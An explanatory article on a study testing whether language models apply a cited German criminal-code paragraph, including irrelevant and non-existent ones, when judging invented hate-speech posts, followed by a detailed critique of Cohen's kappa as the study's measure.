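# How language models answer when a prompt cites a fictitious or irrelevant legal provision

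## What is a model asked when a prompt cites a criminal-code paragraph?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers train these models on huge collections of writing, including statutes, court decisions and legal commentary, and many people now ask them legal questions. Some ask whether a text is a crime under a particular provision, for instance whether a social media post is punishable under § 130 of the German Criminal Code, which covers incitement to hatred.

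A prompt can also ask about the same post under the wrong paragraph, such as the one on water pollution, or under a paragraph that does not exist. A model that applies the cited rule should then change its answer, while a model that responds only to how hateful the post looks would keep it. Ludwig, Zesch and Zufall (2025) tested this in *Conditioning Large Language Models on Legal Systems*. The models' verdicts mostly still agreed, more than chance would explain, with the ones that legal experts had reached under § 130. Whether that is a failure, and of what kind, depends on what the right answers were under criminal law.

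A *provision* is a numbered rule in a statute. German statutes mark each one with the sign §, which Germans read as "paragraph" and English translators usually translate as "section". A provision is *irrelevant* if it exists but has no bearing on the text being judged, and *fictitious* if it does not exist.

### Applying § 130(1) to a post

To apply a provision, lawyers find the rule that might fit, split it into its elements (the separate conditions it sets), and test the facts against each element in turn. All the elements must be met. The Federal Ministry of Justice's *German Criminal Code*, an English translation of the code as it stood in late 2021, defines an unlawful act in § 11 as "only an act which fulfils all the elements of a criminal provision".

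The first subsection of § 130, written § 130(1), sets requirements for both the target and the conduct. The target can be a national, racial or religious group, a group with a common ethnic origin, a section of the population, or an individual targeted for belonging to one of these. The speaker must incite hatred against the target, call for violent or arbitrary measures against it, or violate the human dignity of others by insulting, maliciously maligning or defaming it.

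Whichever alternative applies, the speaker must also act intentionally and "in a manner suited to causing a disturbance of the public peace". Intent is required because § 15 of the code limits liability to intentional conduct unless the law expressly extends it to negligence. The penalty is three months to five years in prison. *Strafrechtsverschärfung* (Rath, 2026) describes a government bill under which people sentenced to at least a year for incitement to hatred could also lose the right to stand for election.

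Ludwig and colleagues use a shorter test from earlier research by Zufall and others. Under this two-stage test, a post is punishable if it targets a protected group and subjects that group to at least one of the listed kinds of conduct. The test leaves out public peace and intent, which seems reasonable when the only evidence is a line of text, with no information about its author, audience or occasion.

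Take an invented post: "The Dutch in our town are stingy and they can't park." The target element holds, since the Dutch are a national group. The conduct element is where the post falls short:

- **Inciting hatred.** Germany's Federal Court of Justice has held that incitement must be objectively suited to heightening a hostile attitude "that goes beyond mere rejection and contempt". A grumble about parking may express contempt, but it hardly goes beyond it.
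- **Calling for measures.** The post calls for nothing at all.
- **Violating human dignity.** "Stingy" is an insult in the everyday sense. The statute, however, asks for an insult that violates human dignity, and this one comes nowhere near that.

Because the post involves none of the listed conduct, it is not punishable under § 130(1), and the lawyer doesn't need to decide whether it could disturb the public peace. If a second sentence urged the neighbours to drive the Dutch out with clubs, the post would call for violent measures against a national group. A lawyer would then very probably find it punishable if its author had published it where the whole town could read it.

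Even fairly short phrases can be punishable, depending on the context. In *1 BvR 479/20*, the Federal Constitutional Court let stand the conviction of a former chairman of the party Die Rechte, who had called the head of a Jewish community an "insolent Jewish functionary" and used the internet to urge a boycott of Jewish organisations. The court judged the effect of the words in context, including German history. In *Antisemitische Volksverhetzung*, Hoven and Witting describe the task of § 130 as separating legitimate opinion, even when controversial, from incitement, and note that the provision has been broadly criticised since its introduction. An expert applying § 130(1) therefore has to judge where opinion ends and incitement begins, which is itself contested.

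Judging that a post is punishable under § 130(1) is also narrower than judging that it is hate speech. The strafrecht-online lecture notes *Hate speech im Internet* give "He is Greek, but really hard-working" as an example of a remark with elements of hate speech, because it sounds friendly but rests on a derogatory assumption about Greeks. It is hard to see how that remark meets the elements of § 130(1). Still, the two judgments overlap a great deal. Most posts that call for violence against a minority are both hateful and punishable, so a model that responded only to the hatefulness would often give the same answer as a lawyer.

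### The other paragraphs and the correct answers

Ludwig and colleagues replaced § 130 with six other paragraph numbers. Four of them appear in the table of contents of Legislationline's *Criminal Code*, a copy of the German code with amendments up to November 2024. The table ends at § 358, so the other two numbers don't correspond to any provision.

| Cited provision | What it covers | Correct answer for a post that incites hatred |
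|---|---|---|
| § 120 | Freeing a prisoner, or encouraging or supporting an escape | No |
| § 123 | Trespass: entering someone's premises unlawfully, or staying after a request to leave | No |
| § 300 | Especially serious cases of bribery in business and healthcare | No |
| § 324 | Polluting a body of water without authorisation | No |
| § 400 | Nothing | There is no such provision |
| § 1000 | Nothing | There is no such provision |

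The four real provisions get a "no" for the same reason that the parking post got one under § 130(1): the elements are missing. A post does not enter a building, and it does not contaminate a river. § 300 is a slightly odd choice, since it creates no offence of its own. It raises the sentence for bribery offences that §§ 299, 299a and 299b define, so without bribery there is nothing for it to act on. (Its sentencing range happens to be the same as that of § 130(1), three months to five years.)

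§ 120 covers encouraging a prisoner to escape, which people can do in words alone, so a post might well fall under it. Whether a provision is irrelevant therefore depends on the text, and one has to check it for the texts at hand. If a post's only offence is to stir up hatred against a minority, § 120 is as irrelevant as the paragraph on water pollution.

When a prompt asks whether a post is punishable under an irrelevant provision such as § 123, a "no" means only that the post is not punishable under that provision. Its author could still be sentenced to prison under § 130(1). The most useful reply would probably say that § 123 deals with trespass and does not apply, and that § 130 is the provision to look at.

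For a fictitious provision the reasoning stops earlier, at the step where the lawyer looks up the rule. There are no elements to test. § 1 of the code, in the translation by the Federal Ministry of Justice, allows a penalty only if the law established criminal liability before the act, and a paragraph that nobody enacted establishes none. So the full answer is that the Criminal Code has no § 1000. (The code's name matters here, because the German Civil Code is much longer and does have a § 1000.)

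A bare "no" is correct about liability, since nothing is punishable under § 1000, but it leaves the person who asked believing that § 1000 exists and that somebody has checked the post against it. Ludwig and colleagues expected the answer "not relevant" for real and missing paragraphs alike. That standard is sensible for counting verdicts, but it is lenient for judging replies because a reply can meet it without saying that the paragraph doesn't exist.

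Mild posts are of little use in such a test. The correct verdict on the post about the Dutch and their parking is "no" under § 130(1), trespass or water pollution, so a model could ignore the cited paragraph and still be right each time. The test needs posts that experts call punishable under § 130(1), because the correct verdict on those changes from "yes" to "no" when the prompt cites one of the other provisions instead.

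### Answering from training and answering from the prompt

A language model can answer from its training and from the prompt, which is the text the user supplies with the question. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it assigns high probabilities to likely continuations of a text. If many training texts mention § 123 of the Criminal Code alongside trespass, the model can usually complete "§ 123 deals with" correctly. It does not look the provision up unless it is connected to a search tool. A model can also apply a rule stated in the prompt, even if that rule never appeared in its training.

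Ludwig and colleagues used two kinds of prompt. Their *number-only prompt* consists of the question "Is the following text criminally relevant according to § 130 StGB, (1)?" followed by the post. StGB is the abbreviation for the German Criminal Code. They call this "Statutory Title Conditioning", although the example they print contains only the provision's number, without the heading that would reveal its subject. The model must therefore recall the rule from training to apply it. A *text prompt* contains the provision's wording, either the original or a simplified version that begins "Anyone who incites hatred against people because they have a certain origin", and the question of whether the post is criminally relevant according to that text. § 400 and § 1000 have no wording to quote, so the study has only number-only prompts for them.

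The wording in the prompt can differ from what the model learned in training, for one thing because statutes change. The extract in *Strafgesetzbuch*, from the Bundeswahlleiterin, Germany's federal election authority, records an amendment to the code dated 20 March 2026. The Bundestag's *Bundesrat will Leugnung von Israels Existenzrecht bestrafen* (2026) reports that the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, has proposed a bill that would make denying Israel's right to exist an offence under § 130. A model whose training ended before such a change can at best reproduce the old wording unless the prompt supplies the new one.

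The disagreement is greater when the provision is irrelevant. The prompt contains a rule about trespass, while the post resembles thousands of texts that people have discussed as hate speech. Both influence the answer, and a one-word "yes" does not show which had more influence.

### Three things that "hallucination" can mean

Writers on language models use the word *hallucination* for several different faults, and a prompt that cites a wrong criminal-code paragraph can cause at least three of them.

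A model's answer can include invented facts about the law. For example, an answer about § 1000 might state that the provision punishes agitation on online platforms, or cite a ruling that no court ever gave.

A model can also depart from the text it was given. For example, the prompt quotes § 123, the provision on trespass, in full, and the model answers that the post is punishable under that text because it degrades a religious minority. The post may do so, but the text on trespass does not make that punishable.

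A model can also accept a false premise, which is an untrue assumption in the question. "Is this post punishable under § 1000?" assumes that § 1000 exists. If it doesn't, a model that answers "no" without saying so has accepted the premise, even though it has invented nothing and had no supplied text to depart from.

Ludwig and colleagues use "hallucination" in a sense that doesn't match any one of these. They say the models tend to disregard the paragraph in the prompt and, in doing so, hallucinate their answers. They mean that the verdict has no basis in the cited rule, which fits the experiment, so here a hallucination is a verdict given under a provision that cannot yield it. A "yes" under § 123 counts, whether the prompt quoted the paragraph or only cited its number. A "yes" under § 1000 also counts, since the model has accepted the false premise and then invented criminal liability.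 A plain "no" under § 1000 does not count, because the verdict is true. The model has still missed the false premise, but that error does less damage.

Under this definition, a hallucinated verdict can still be right about whether a post is illegal. For example, a model might label a post punishable under the paragraph on water pollution when the post actually violates § 130(1). A reader who only wanted to know whether the post was illegal would get the correct answer and have no reason to notice that the stated ground is false.

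## What did models do when the paragraph was irrelevant or did not exist?

Ludwig and colleagues gave two language models from 2024, Command R+ and Qwen 2, prompts that cited six paragraphs other than § 130, including ones on trespass and water pollution and one numbered 1000. The models still classified the posts roughly as legal experts do under § 130. In almost every case, their classifications matched the experts' § 130 labels better than when the prompt cited § 130 itself.

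The researchers ran this test because of an unexpected result in a larger experiment, which compared ten kinds of prompt about the same posts. Some prompts asked whether the constitution's guarantee of free speech covered the post, some quoted § 130(1), and the most detailed ones explained the offence step by step, with definitions and examples from court decisions. Of the prompts based on the statute, the number-only prompt contained the least information, yet for three of the four models it did at least as well as any of the others. This made the researchers doubt whether the models understood the task, so they changed the number and kept the posts the same.

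### Where the posts came from

The posts come from a dataset that Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues built for *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech* (2022) to test whether people without legal training can judge posts as lawyers do. The team used public prosecutors in Cologne who specialise in cybercrime as the standard of comparison. Zufall and Zesch worked on both studies.

Zufall and colleagues gave prosecutors invented posts because the prosecutors would have had to open an investigation into every punishable post they received. The invented posts had never been published, so they were not punishable, however vile the wording.

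Nine students wrote the texts. They received a list of target groups, some real hate posts as examples, and instructions to write short texts that would presumably amount to incitement to hatred. The researchers found the results nearly indistinguishable in form from real posts, but could not check whether the students had favoured certain topics.

The full dataset has 1,000 German posts, and most of them are real. They come from Twitter, newspaper comment sections, court decisions and similar sources. Because readers could trace real posts back to the people who wrote them, the researchers released only the invented ones, and those are the posts that Ludwig and colleagues used. (They count 150, while the 2022 paper counts 156 in one place and 157 in another. The difference is too small to matter much.)

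The students were all trying to write incitement, so harmless posts are probably rare in this set. But Zufall and colleagues also had the posts labelled under the European Union's minimum standard for hate speech laws, and only 13.5 percent of the invented posts, about 21, counted as punishable. The share under § 130 may well be higher, because German law also protects "sections of the population" such as refugees, whom the EU standard leaves out, but many of the posts are presumably still hateful without being punishable.

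The two can be hard to tell apart. Zufall, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Operationalizing the legal concept of 'Incitement to Hatred' as an NLP task*, treat the bare slogan "Refugees out!" as protected speech because it does not in itself urge anyone to act. A post that says people should hunt refugees down and deport them counts as a call for violent or arbitrary measures. A model that said "yes" to every hateful post would miss this distinction and agree poorly with the experts. To agree with them, it has to pick out something closer to the worst posts.

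### How well people agreed

Three groups of people judged the invented posts:

- Three legal experts decided on the basis of their training, without a scheme to follow.
- Two laypeople worked through a set of yes/no questions that Zufall and colleagues had derived from the law, such as whether the post targets a group and whether it incites violence.
- Three other laypeople had only the text of § 130 and their own understanding of it.

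Ludwig and colleagues compare all of them, and the models, using Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level. They compute kappa for each pair of label sets and take the average, because there are several experts.

The experts reached .79 among themselves. Laypeople who had the yes/no questions scored .48, and those who had only the statute scored .31. The researchers also trained a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, on word statistics from the labelled posts, and it scored .23.

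The last baseline scored .02. The published study describes it as a majority classifier, which always gives the most common answer, but the preprint by Ludwig and colleagues labels it "Random" in the results. A majority classifier should score exactly 0, so "Random" seems the more accurate label. Either way, a method that learns nothing from the posts scores about .02.

### From prompt to verdict

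Ludwig and colleagues print the number-only prompt, which cites a paragraph without its title, just for § 130. They presumably changed the number for the other paragraphs.

Small changes in wording can shift a model's answers considerably, so Ludwig and colleagues wrote six paraphrases of the instruction for each task and averaged the results. With 150 posts, this gave 900 answers per model for each cited paragraph.

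Each model first replied in free text. The researchers then asked it to convert its reply into JSON, a rigid format that a program can read, and corrected minor errors, such as a wrong bracket, by hand. They split the task because earlier research had found that models do worse when they have to answer in a fixed format from the start. The score is based only on the verdict in the JSON, not on anything else the model wrote about the paragraph.

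### The results

A higher score is better only in the first row of the table. For the wrong paragraphs, a high score is a bad sign, because a model that applied the cited rule would answer "not relevant" to every post, and its agreement with the experts' § 130 labels would be about 0.

| Cited provision | Subject | Command R+ | Qwen 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| § 130 | Incitement to hatred | .32 | .29 |
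| § 120 | Freeing prisoners | .52 | .35 |
| § 123 | Trespass | .52 | .34 |
| § 300 | Serious cases of bribery | .46 | .28 |
| § 324 | Water pollution | .48 | .36 |
| § 400 | Does not exist | .40 | .37 |
| § 1000 | Does not exist | .41 | .36 |

All twelve scores for the wrong paragraphs are far from 0. Eleven are higher than the same model's score for § 130, and the other, Qwen 2 on bribery, is .01 lower.

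Command R+ agreed least with the experts' judgments on incitement to hatred when the prompt cited the correct paragraph. Its two best scores, both .52, came from prompts that cited the paragraphs on freeing prisoners and on trespass. These were the highest overall scores in the study. In the main experiment, which tested four models with ten kinds of prompt, the highest overall score was .41.

Whether the paragraph existed made no consistent difference. Command R+ averaged about .50 for the four real but irrelevant paragraphs and about .40 for the two fictitious ones. Qwen 2 averaged roughly .33 for the real paragraphs and .37 for the fictitious ones.

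Models given the wrong paragraph number usually agreed with the experts more than laypeople did, even though the laypeople had the text of § 130 in front of them. Eleven of the twelve model scores are above the laypeople's .31, though still far below the .79 that the experts reached among themselves.

Nobody asked the laypeople to judge the posts under the provision on water pollution, so there is no human score for the wrong paragraphs. Most people would presumably have answered "no" every time or asked whether there had been a mistake.

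### Did the models disregard the paragraph?

Ludwig and colleagues conclude that the models "tend to disregard the specific paragraph provided in the prompt". They start from the fact that a model which gives every post the same answer cannot agree with the experts beyond chance. To score above 0, a model has to say "yes" to some posts and "no" to others, and its "yes" verdicts have to fall on posts that the experts called punishable more often than chance would predict.

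Neither the paragraph on water pollution nor § 1000, which has no content, gives a basis for dividing the posts in this way. The prompts within a run differ only in the post, so the division must come from the posts and from whatever the model has learned about such texts.

This part of the argument seems solid. The verdicts did not follow from the cited rules, and at least some of them were hallucinations under the definition in the previous section, provided that the JSON recorded the replies faithfully. But "disregard" suggests that the models had the rule available and set it aside, which the number-only results can't establish.

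Alternatively, the models may not have known what the numbers stood for. People write a lot about § 130, and probably much less about § 300. Someone who had never heard of § 324 might well assume it was relevant if asked whether a hateful post was criminal under it. Ludwig and colleagues do not report asking the models what the paragraphs cover, which would have been a simple check. When they repeated the test with the wording of the real paragraphs in the prompt, Command R+'s agreement fell close to chance, so missing knowledge was probably part of the problem for that model.

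Lack of knowledge is a weaker excuse in the case of § 1000. A model has no content to recall, but it could know that the code ends long before that number, or at least say that it did not recognise the paragraph.

The cited number may also have had some influence. If Command R+ had ignored it completely, its scores should have been about the same in every row, but they range from .32 to .52. Some of this variation may be noise, and the study gives no margins of error. For a single pair of label sets on 150 posts, the standard error of a kappa in this range is roughly .1. Averaging over experts and paraphrases reduces it somewhat, and comparisons between rows are more reliable because they use the same posts. A gap of .01 or .02 is still too small to interpret, while the gap between .32 and .52 might be real.

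If the effect is real, over-flagging could explain it. In *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping*, von Cossel (2026) gave six models posts from the full version of the same dataset, with a short prompt that named § 130(1) and the offence, incitement to hatred, and required a "y" or an "n". Measured against the labels on which two laypeople agreed, the models answered "y" far too often. They caught between 89 and 100 percent of the punishable posts, but only 28 to 37 percent of the posts they flagged were punishable. Results were similar on a subset of 102 posts labelled by a legal expert.

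Command R+ may have done the same under § 130, and an unfamiliar or unsuitable paragraph number may have made it less likely to answer "yes". If it still judged posts by their content, it would then have answered "yes" only to the most extreme ones, which experts are most likely to call punishable. Its agreement with the experts would have risen, even though every "yes" was wrong under the cited paragraph. This is a guess, and testing it would require the number of "yes" verdicts for each paragraph, which the study does not report.

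The most extreme posts are also the easiest to recognise. Zufall and colleagues compared two laypeople with a lawyer on about a hundred posts from the full dataset. The kappas were .64 and .74 for whether a post incites violence, but .39 and .00 for whether it incites hatred. A model could recognise a call to burn or shoot people without being given any legal paragraph.

### What the published results leave open

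The biggest gap is that Ludwig and colleagues publish no analysis of the free-text answers, so readers cannot tell whether either model ever wrote that § 1000 does not exist or that § 123 is about trespass.

The omission could even affect the scores. A model might have replied, "The Criminal Code has no § 1000, but this post is probably punishable under § 130." That would be a very good answer, but when the model turned it into a JSON verdict on whether the post was criminally relevant, it might have written "yes". Enough such replies would raise the agreement with the experts and make the model look as if it had ignored the paragraph when it had corrected the question. It is hard to judge how likely this is, because the study's appendix gives examples of the legal prompts but not of the formatting instruction. It seems unlikely to account for all of the agreement, since models of that generation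 would have had to identify the wrong number very often. Reading a few dozen replies would show whether it happened often enough to matter.

The test also covers only two of the four models in the main experiment, with no reason given. Omitting Llama 3.1 matters little, because its number-only score under § 130 was just .05. Omitting Phi-3 matters more, because it scored .41, the best of the four with this prompt, and testing it could have shown whether that score depended on the paragraph.

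Alternatively, the models may have seen the posts and their labels during training, because the invented part of the dataset is public. A model that had memorised the labels might repeat them whatever paragraph number the prompt cited. Ludwig and colleagues can't rule this out, but they consider it unlikely because the models did poorly overall. That is a fair argument, since a model that remembered the labels should have scored well above .32 when the prompt cited § 130.

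Finally, the labels concern one offence in one country's law. This kind of error may be especially likely with hate speech, because a model can classify a post as hateful without any legal knowledge. The experiment does not show whether the same thing would happen with, say, tax evasion.

### Newer models

A search found no repeat of the test on models from 2026. Command R+ and Qwen 2 are far behind current models, so their scores are poor evidence of what a current model would do with § 1000. A repeat would be easy to run because the invented posts are public, the prompt is a single sentence, and each paragraph needs only 900 answers.

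Two studies from 2026 address a similar question, although their prompts don't cite a wrong paragraph. The first, by von Cossel, used models from 2024 and 2025. The prompts limited the question to § 130(1), yet in most of the setups without a fixed logical structure the models also flagged posts about Holocaust denial, which has its own rule in § 130(3), sometimes even when a post merely mentioned it. Von Cossel attributes this to the general offensiveness of such posts or to the models' knowledge of the neighbouring rule, and calls the broader tendency to treat morally offensive content as illegal "scope drift". Going from subsection 1 to subsection 3 is a much smaller error than finding incitement in the paragraph on water pollution, but in both cases the verdict goes beyond the rule that the prompt cites.

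In the second study, *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026*, Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher (2026) built directly on the prompts of Ludwig and colleagues but tested different offences. They asked newer models whether German tweets were punishable as insult or defamation under §§ 185 to 187. Their shortest prompt includes the paragraphs' titles as well as their numbers, so it gives a model more information than the number-only prompt.

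With that prompt and no examples, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored .440 on macro F1, which averages a model's F1 scores on punishable and non-punishable posts and has a maximum of 1. About 13 percent of the labelled tweets are punishable, so always answering "no" would score about .47. GPT-5.5 scored .716 when Gnadt and colleagues split the task into steps and added examples. They switched off the models' thinking modes, so the .440 score may understate what such a model can do when it reasons before answering.

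## What does agreement at chance level show, and what can it hide?

Ludwig and colleagues treated a kappa well above 0 under a wrong paragraph as a sign that the model was not applying that paragraph. But a kappa near 0 doesn't show that the model was applying it correctly. A model that calls every post punishable under § 1000 scores 0, even though its answers could hardly be worse.

### How kappa works

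Two people who rarely say "yes" will agree on most posts even if neither has read them. Cohen's kappa corrects for such luck with this formula:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, the share of posts on which the two labels match. The chance agreement, p_e, is the share that would match on average if each person gave the same number of yeses but assigned them to posts at random. The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the largest value the numerator could take.

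*Measurement in Health and Disease*, a University of York teaching page, gives an example in which observer A says "yes" to 20 of 100 cases. Observer B also says "yes" to 20, ten of them the same as A's. Observer C says "no" to all 100. B and C each agree with A on 80 cases, but B's kappa with A is .37 and C's is 0.

C's score is not an accident of those numbers. Let a be the share of posts that an expert calls punishable. Let b be the model's *yes-rate*, the share of posts that the model calls punishable under the cited provision. By chance, both say "yes" on a share ab of the posts and both say "no" on a share (1 − a)(1 − b), so

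p_e = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

For a model that always says "no", b is 0 and p_e is 1 − a. Its observed agreement is also 1 − a, because it matches the expert on exactly the posts the expert calls not punishable. The numerator is therefore 0, so kappa is 0 whatever the value of a. For a model that always says "yes", b is 1, both kinds of agreement equal a, and kappa is again 0.

The proof holds unless the expert also says "no" to everything, in which case p_e is 1 and the formula divides 0 by 0. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls kappa "undefined, not perfect" in the same situation, where two reviewers pass every item.

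The exception matters here because the correct answers under § 1000 are all "no". Compared with those answers, a perfect model would get an undefined kappa, and a model that said "yes" once or 150 times would get exactly 0. Kappa therefore can't measure correctness in this test, only how closely the verdicts resemble the experts' answers to a different question about § 130.

### Five ways to answer about § 1000

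Suppose, with numbers made up for illustration, that an expert judges 50 of the 150 posts punishable under § 130, and someone then asks a model whether each of the 150 is punishable under § 1000. No post is punishable under § 1000, so the number of "yes" answers is the number of wrong verdicts.

| The model's answers | Yeses (all wrong) | Yeses on the expert's 50 posts | p_o | p_e | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
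| Always "no" | 0 | 0 | .67 | .67 | 0 |
| Always "yes" | 150 | 50 | .33 | .33 | 0 |
| 60 yeses at random | 60 | about 20 | .53 | .53 | about 0 |
| 60 yeses, mostly on the expert's posts | 60 | 40 | .80 | .53 | .57 |
| 5 yeses, all on the expert's posts | 5 | 5 | .70 | .66 | .13 |

The first three models have the same kappa, with 0, 150 and 60 errors. The last model makes five errors and gets a higher kappa than the one that is wrong about every post, although a high kappa is supposed to be a bad sign here. Delgado and Tibau (2019), in *Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification*, show that even in ordinary use, kappa can rank a worse classifier above a better one when the classes are unbalanced. When the prompt cites a wrong paragraph, ranking models by kappa can give a completely different order from ranking them by errors.

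Rearranging the formula makes it clearer what kappa responds to. If h is the share of posts on which the model and the expert both say "yes", then

κ = 2(h − ab) / (a + b − 2ab)

So kappa is above 0 exactly when h is larger than ab, the overlap expected by chance. A score clearly above 0 therefore shows that the verdicts track something the § 130 labels also track, which might be hatefulness, a call for violence or just the presence of certain words. Kappa doesn't distinguish between these, and even the study's simple word-statistics classifier reached .23.

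A kappa near 0 supports few conclusions, because different behaviors can produce it. The model may have looked up § 1000, found nothing and answered "no" for every post. It may also have guessed, or flagged every post because it judged them all unpleasant. A model that refused to answer could also score 0 if the step that converted replies to JSON recorded refusals as "no". Ludwig and colleagues mention frequent refusals when they added examples of hate speech to the prompts, but don't say how they scored the refusals.

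### The missing yes-rate

The yes-rate would distinguish most of these cases, but the study doesn't report it for any paragraph. In this test, the yes-rate is the error rate, so it should be 0.

Kappa does put some limits on the number of yeses. In the example, a kappa of .41, Command R+'s average score for § 1000, requires at least 17 yeses, nearly all of them on the expert's 50 posts. It allows at most 99, which happens if the model flags all 50 and another 49. The first model flags about one post in nine and the second about two in three. For a kappa of .05, the limits are 2 and 142, which rules out almost nothing.

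The main experiment contains an indirect hint about the yes-rate under § 130. The researchers asked Command R+ both whether each post was punishable and whether the constitution's guarantee of free speech covered it. They counted a pair of answers as contradictory if the model called a post both protected and punishable, or neither. When the prompts only cited the provisions, 60 percent of the pairs were contradictory, or about 90 out of 150. Yet the model's kappas with the experts were similar on the two questions, .41 for free speech and .32 for § 130.

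When two sets of verdicts differ on a post, one of them disagrees with the expert. So in the example, the two sets would need at least 90 disagreements with the expert between them. If neither set had more than 50 yeses, there could be only about 85 disagreements with kappas of .41 and .32. At least one of the two prompts must therefore have produced more yeses than the expert's 50. This fits the suspicion in the previous section that Command R+ flagged too many posts under § 130, but it is only a hint because the number of punishable posts is assumed and the printed scores are averages.

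Reporting the yes-rate takes one extra column. *NPCBench* (2026), a benchmark on care for patients with cancer of the upper throat, compares the labels of AI judges with those of physicians. It reports each judge's kappa alongside its "True rate", the share of labels it marked true. It also gives sensitivity and specificity, the shares of the physicians' positive and negative labels that the judge matched. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw percentage agreement as well as kappa, because kappa is hard to interpret when nearly every answer is "no", as it would be for a good model asked about § 1000.

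### How far from 0 is far enough?

Random answers rarely give a kappa of exactly 0. If a model gives out 60 yeses at random in the example, 20 of them fall on the expert's 50 posts on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.8. Each additional one raises kappa by about .029. The standard error of kappa is therefore about .08, and some 95 percent of random runs would score between −.16 and .16. (The University of York page gives a simpler formula for the standard error at chance level, which comes to .087 here.)

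By that measure, all twelve number-only scores in the previous section are well above chance. The lowest, Qwen 2's .28 for the paragraph on bribery, is more than three standard errors above 0.

The standard error also depends on how often the model says "yes". Sixty random yeses would give a kappa of .13 or more about once in 18 runs. Five random yeses would all have to fall on the expert's posts to give .13, which happens about once in 280 runs. So a low kappa can be quite good evidence of a pattern if the model rarely says "yes", but it is poor evidence if the model says it often, and a reader needs the yes-rate to tell which applies.

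Each printed score is an average of 18 kappas (six paraphrases times three experts). If these were independent, the standard error in the example would fall from .08 to about .02. They are far from independent, because they all concern the same 150 posts, the experts mostly agree with each other, and the six sets of verdicts come from one model, so the true standard error is somewhere between those values. Similarly, the 900 answers per paragraph are less informative than answers about 900 different posts would be. More paraphrases reduce the noise from wording, but they don't reduce the chance variation from which posts the students happened to write.

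Averaging can also conceal good behaviour. Suppose a model answered "no" to every post under two of the six paraphrases and scored about .6 under the other four. Its average would be about .41, the same as if it had scored about .41 under all six. The two cases would call for different remedies, since in the first case people could simply use a better wording.

Because a model's score is averaged over the experts, it can reach 1 only if the experts agree completely. Their agreement with one another was .79. If each pair of experts had that score, a model that copied one expert's labels exactly would average about .86. A model's .52 is therefore a little closer to the best achievable score than its distance from 1 suggests.

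### The number of punishable posts

Kappa also depends on the *base rate*, here the share of posts that the expert calls punishable. The fourth model in the table flags 80 percent of the punishable posts and 20 percent of the others. If it kept those two percentages, its kappa would change as follows:

- With 75 punishable posts out of 150, it would score .60.
- With 50, it scores .57.
- With 20, it would score .41.

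The model is equally good at telling punishable posts from non-punishable ones in all three cases. When punishable posts are rare, false alarms make up a larger share of its yes answers, and more agreement is expected by chance.

The effect can be much larger. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* starts with two examiners who agreed on 53 of 60 eyes. Both had said "yes" in 52 of those 53 cases, and kappa was .18. When the same number of agreements was split almost evenly between "yes" and "no", kappa rose to .77.

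The limits on the yes-rate depend on the base rate under § 130, which is unknown for the invented posts. If 20 posts were punishable instead of 50 (roughly the number under the EU standard), a kappa of .41 would be possible with anywhere from 6 to 56 yeses.

It makes it risky to compare these scores with kappas from other datasets. For the same reason, the common verbal scales, which call .21 to .40 "fair" and .41 to .60 "moderate", are of little use for assessing how well a model judged these posts. Comparisons between the cited paragraphs are not affected in the same way, because every row uses the same posts and expert labels.

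### Is .52 really higher than .32?

Command R+ scored a kappa of .52 when the prompt cited the paragraph on trespass and .32 when it cited § 130. In the example, a kappa of either size has a standard error of about .07. If the two scores came from different sets of posts, the standard error of the difference would be about .10, and the gap of .20 would be two standard errors, which is borderline for statistical significance.

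But both scores come from the same posts and the same expert labels, so they share some random error. A post that an expert labelled oddly can lower both scores, and that effect cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. How much cancels depends on which verdicts changed, which can't be worked out from the two kappas alone.

In the example, a model that flags 109 posts, including all 50 punishable ones, scores .32, and one that flags 88, again including all 50, scores .52. The 88 posts may be the earlier 109 minus 21 harmless ones, in which case 21 verdicts changed, all towards the expert's. Or the two runs may have flagged entirely different harmless posts, in which case 97 verdicts changed, 59 towards the expert's and 38 away.

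McNemar's test compares those two kinds of change and ignores the posts on which nothing changed. A split of 21 to 0 would occur by chance about once in a million times, and a split as uneven as 59 to 38 about once in 25. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) reports this test alongside kappa for pairs of classifiers and treats it as the appropriate test for paired data.

McNemar's test looks at raw agreement. To compare the kappas themselves, one can use a bootstrap, as Vanbelle and Albert, in *A bootstrap method for comparing correlated kappa coefficients*, propose. For this experiment it would go roughly like this:

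1. Draw 150 posts at random from the 150, with repeats allowed.
2. Keep all the answers and expert labels for each drawn post together.
3. Compute the average kappa under each cited paragraph and take the difference.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and see whether the differences are nearly always above 0.

The second step preserves the pairing and prevents the six paraphrases from counting as six separate posts. *Comparing dependent kappa coefficients obtained on multilevel data* (Vanbelle, 2017) covers this kind of repeated judgment in more detail. *NPCBench* similarly uses the same 10,000 random draws for every AI judge.

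Even if the gap is real, fewer false alarms could explain all of it. In the example, the model flags every punishable post both times, and the only difference is that it flags 21 fewer harmless ones.

It would also help to compare the two sets of verdicts with each other instead of with the experts' verdicts. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) shows that kappa between two such sets equals 1 − f / (1 − p_e), where f is the share of verdicts that flip and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. The flip rate is easier to understand than kappa and measures more directly whether changing the paragraph changed the answer. Some verdicts would flip even if one asked the same question twice, so the test needs a repeat run for comparison.

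### Oddities in the printed tables

Several numbers in the study are worth rechecking, including the kappa of .02 for the supposed majority classifier. A classifier that always gives the same answer would have a kappa of 0 with each expert, as the proof above shows, so averaging over experts would also give 0.

The F1 score in the same row is .51. The study doesn't specify the kind of F1, but if it is the macro average, a constant answer can't exceed .50, because it scores 0 on one of the two classes. Random answers can easily produce both numbers, and Zufall and colleagues had used a random baseline with a 50 percent chance of "yes" in their own experiments on the dataset. So the label "Random" in Ludwig and colleagues' preprint is very probably right, and the mistake doesn't affect the models' scores.

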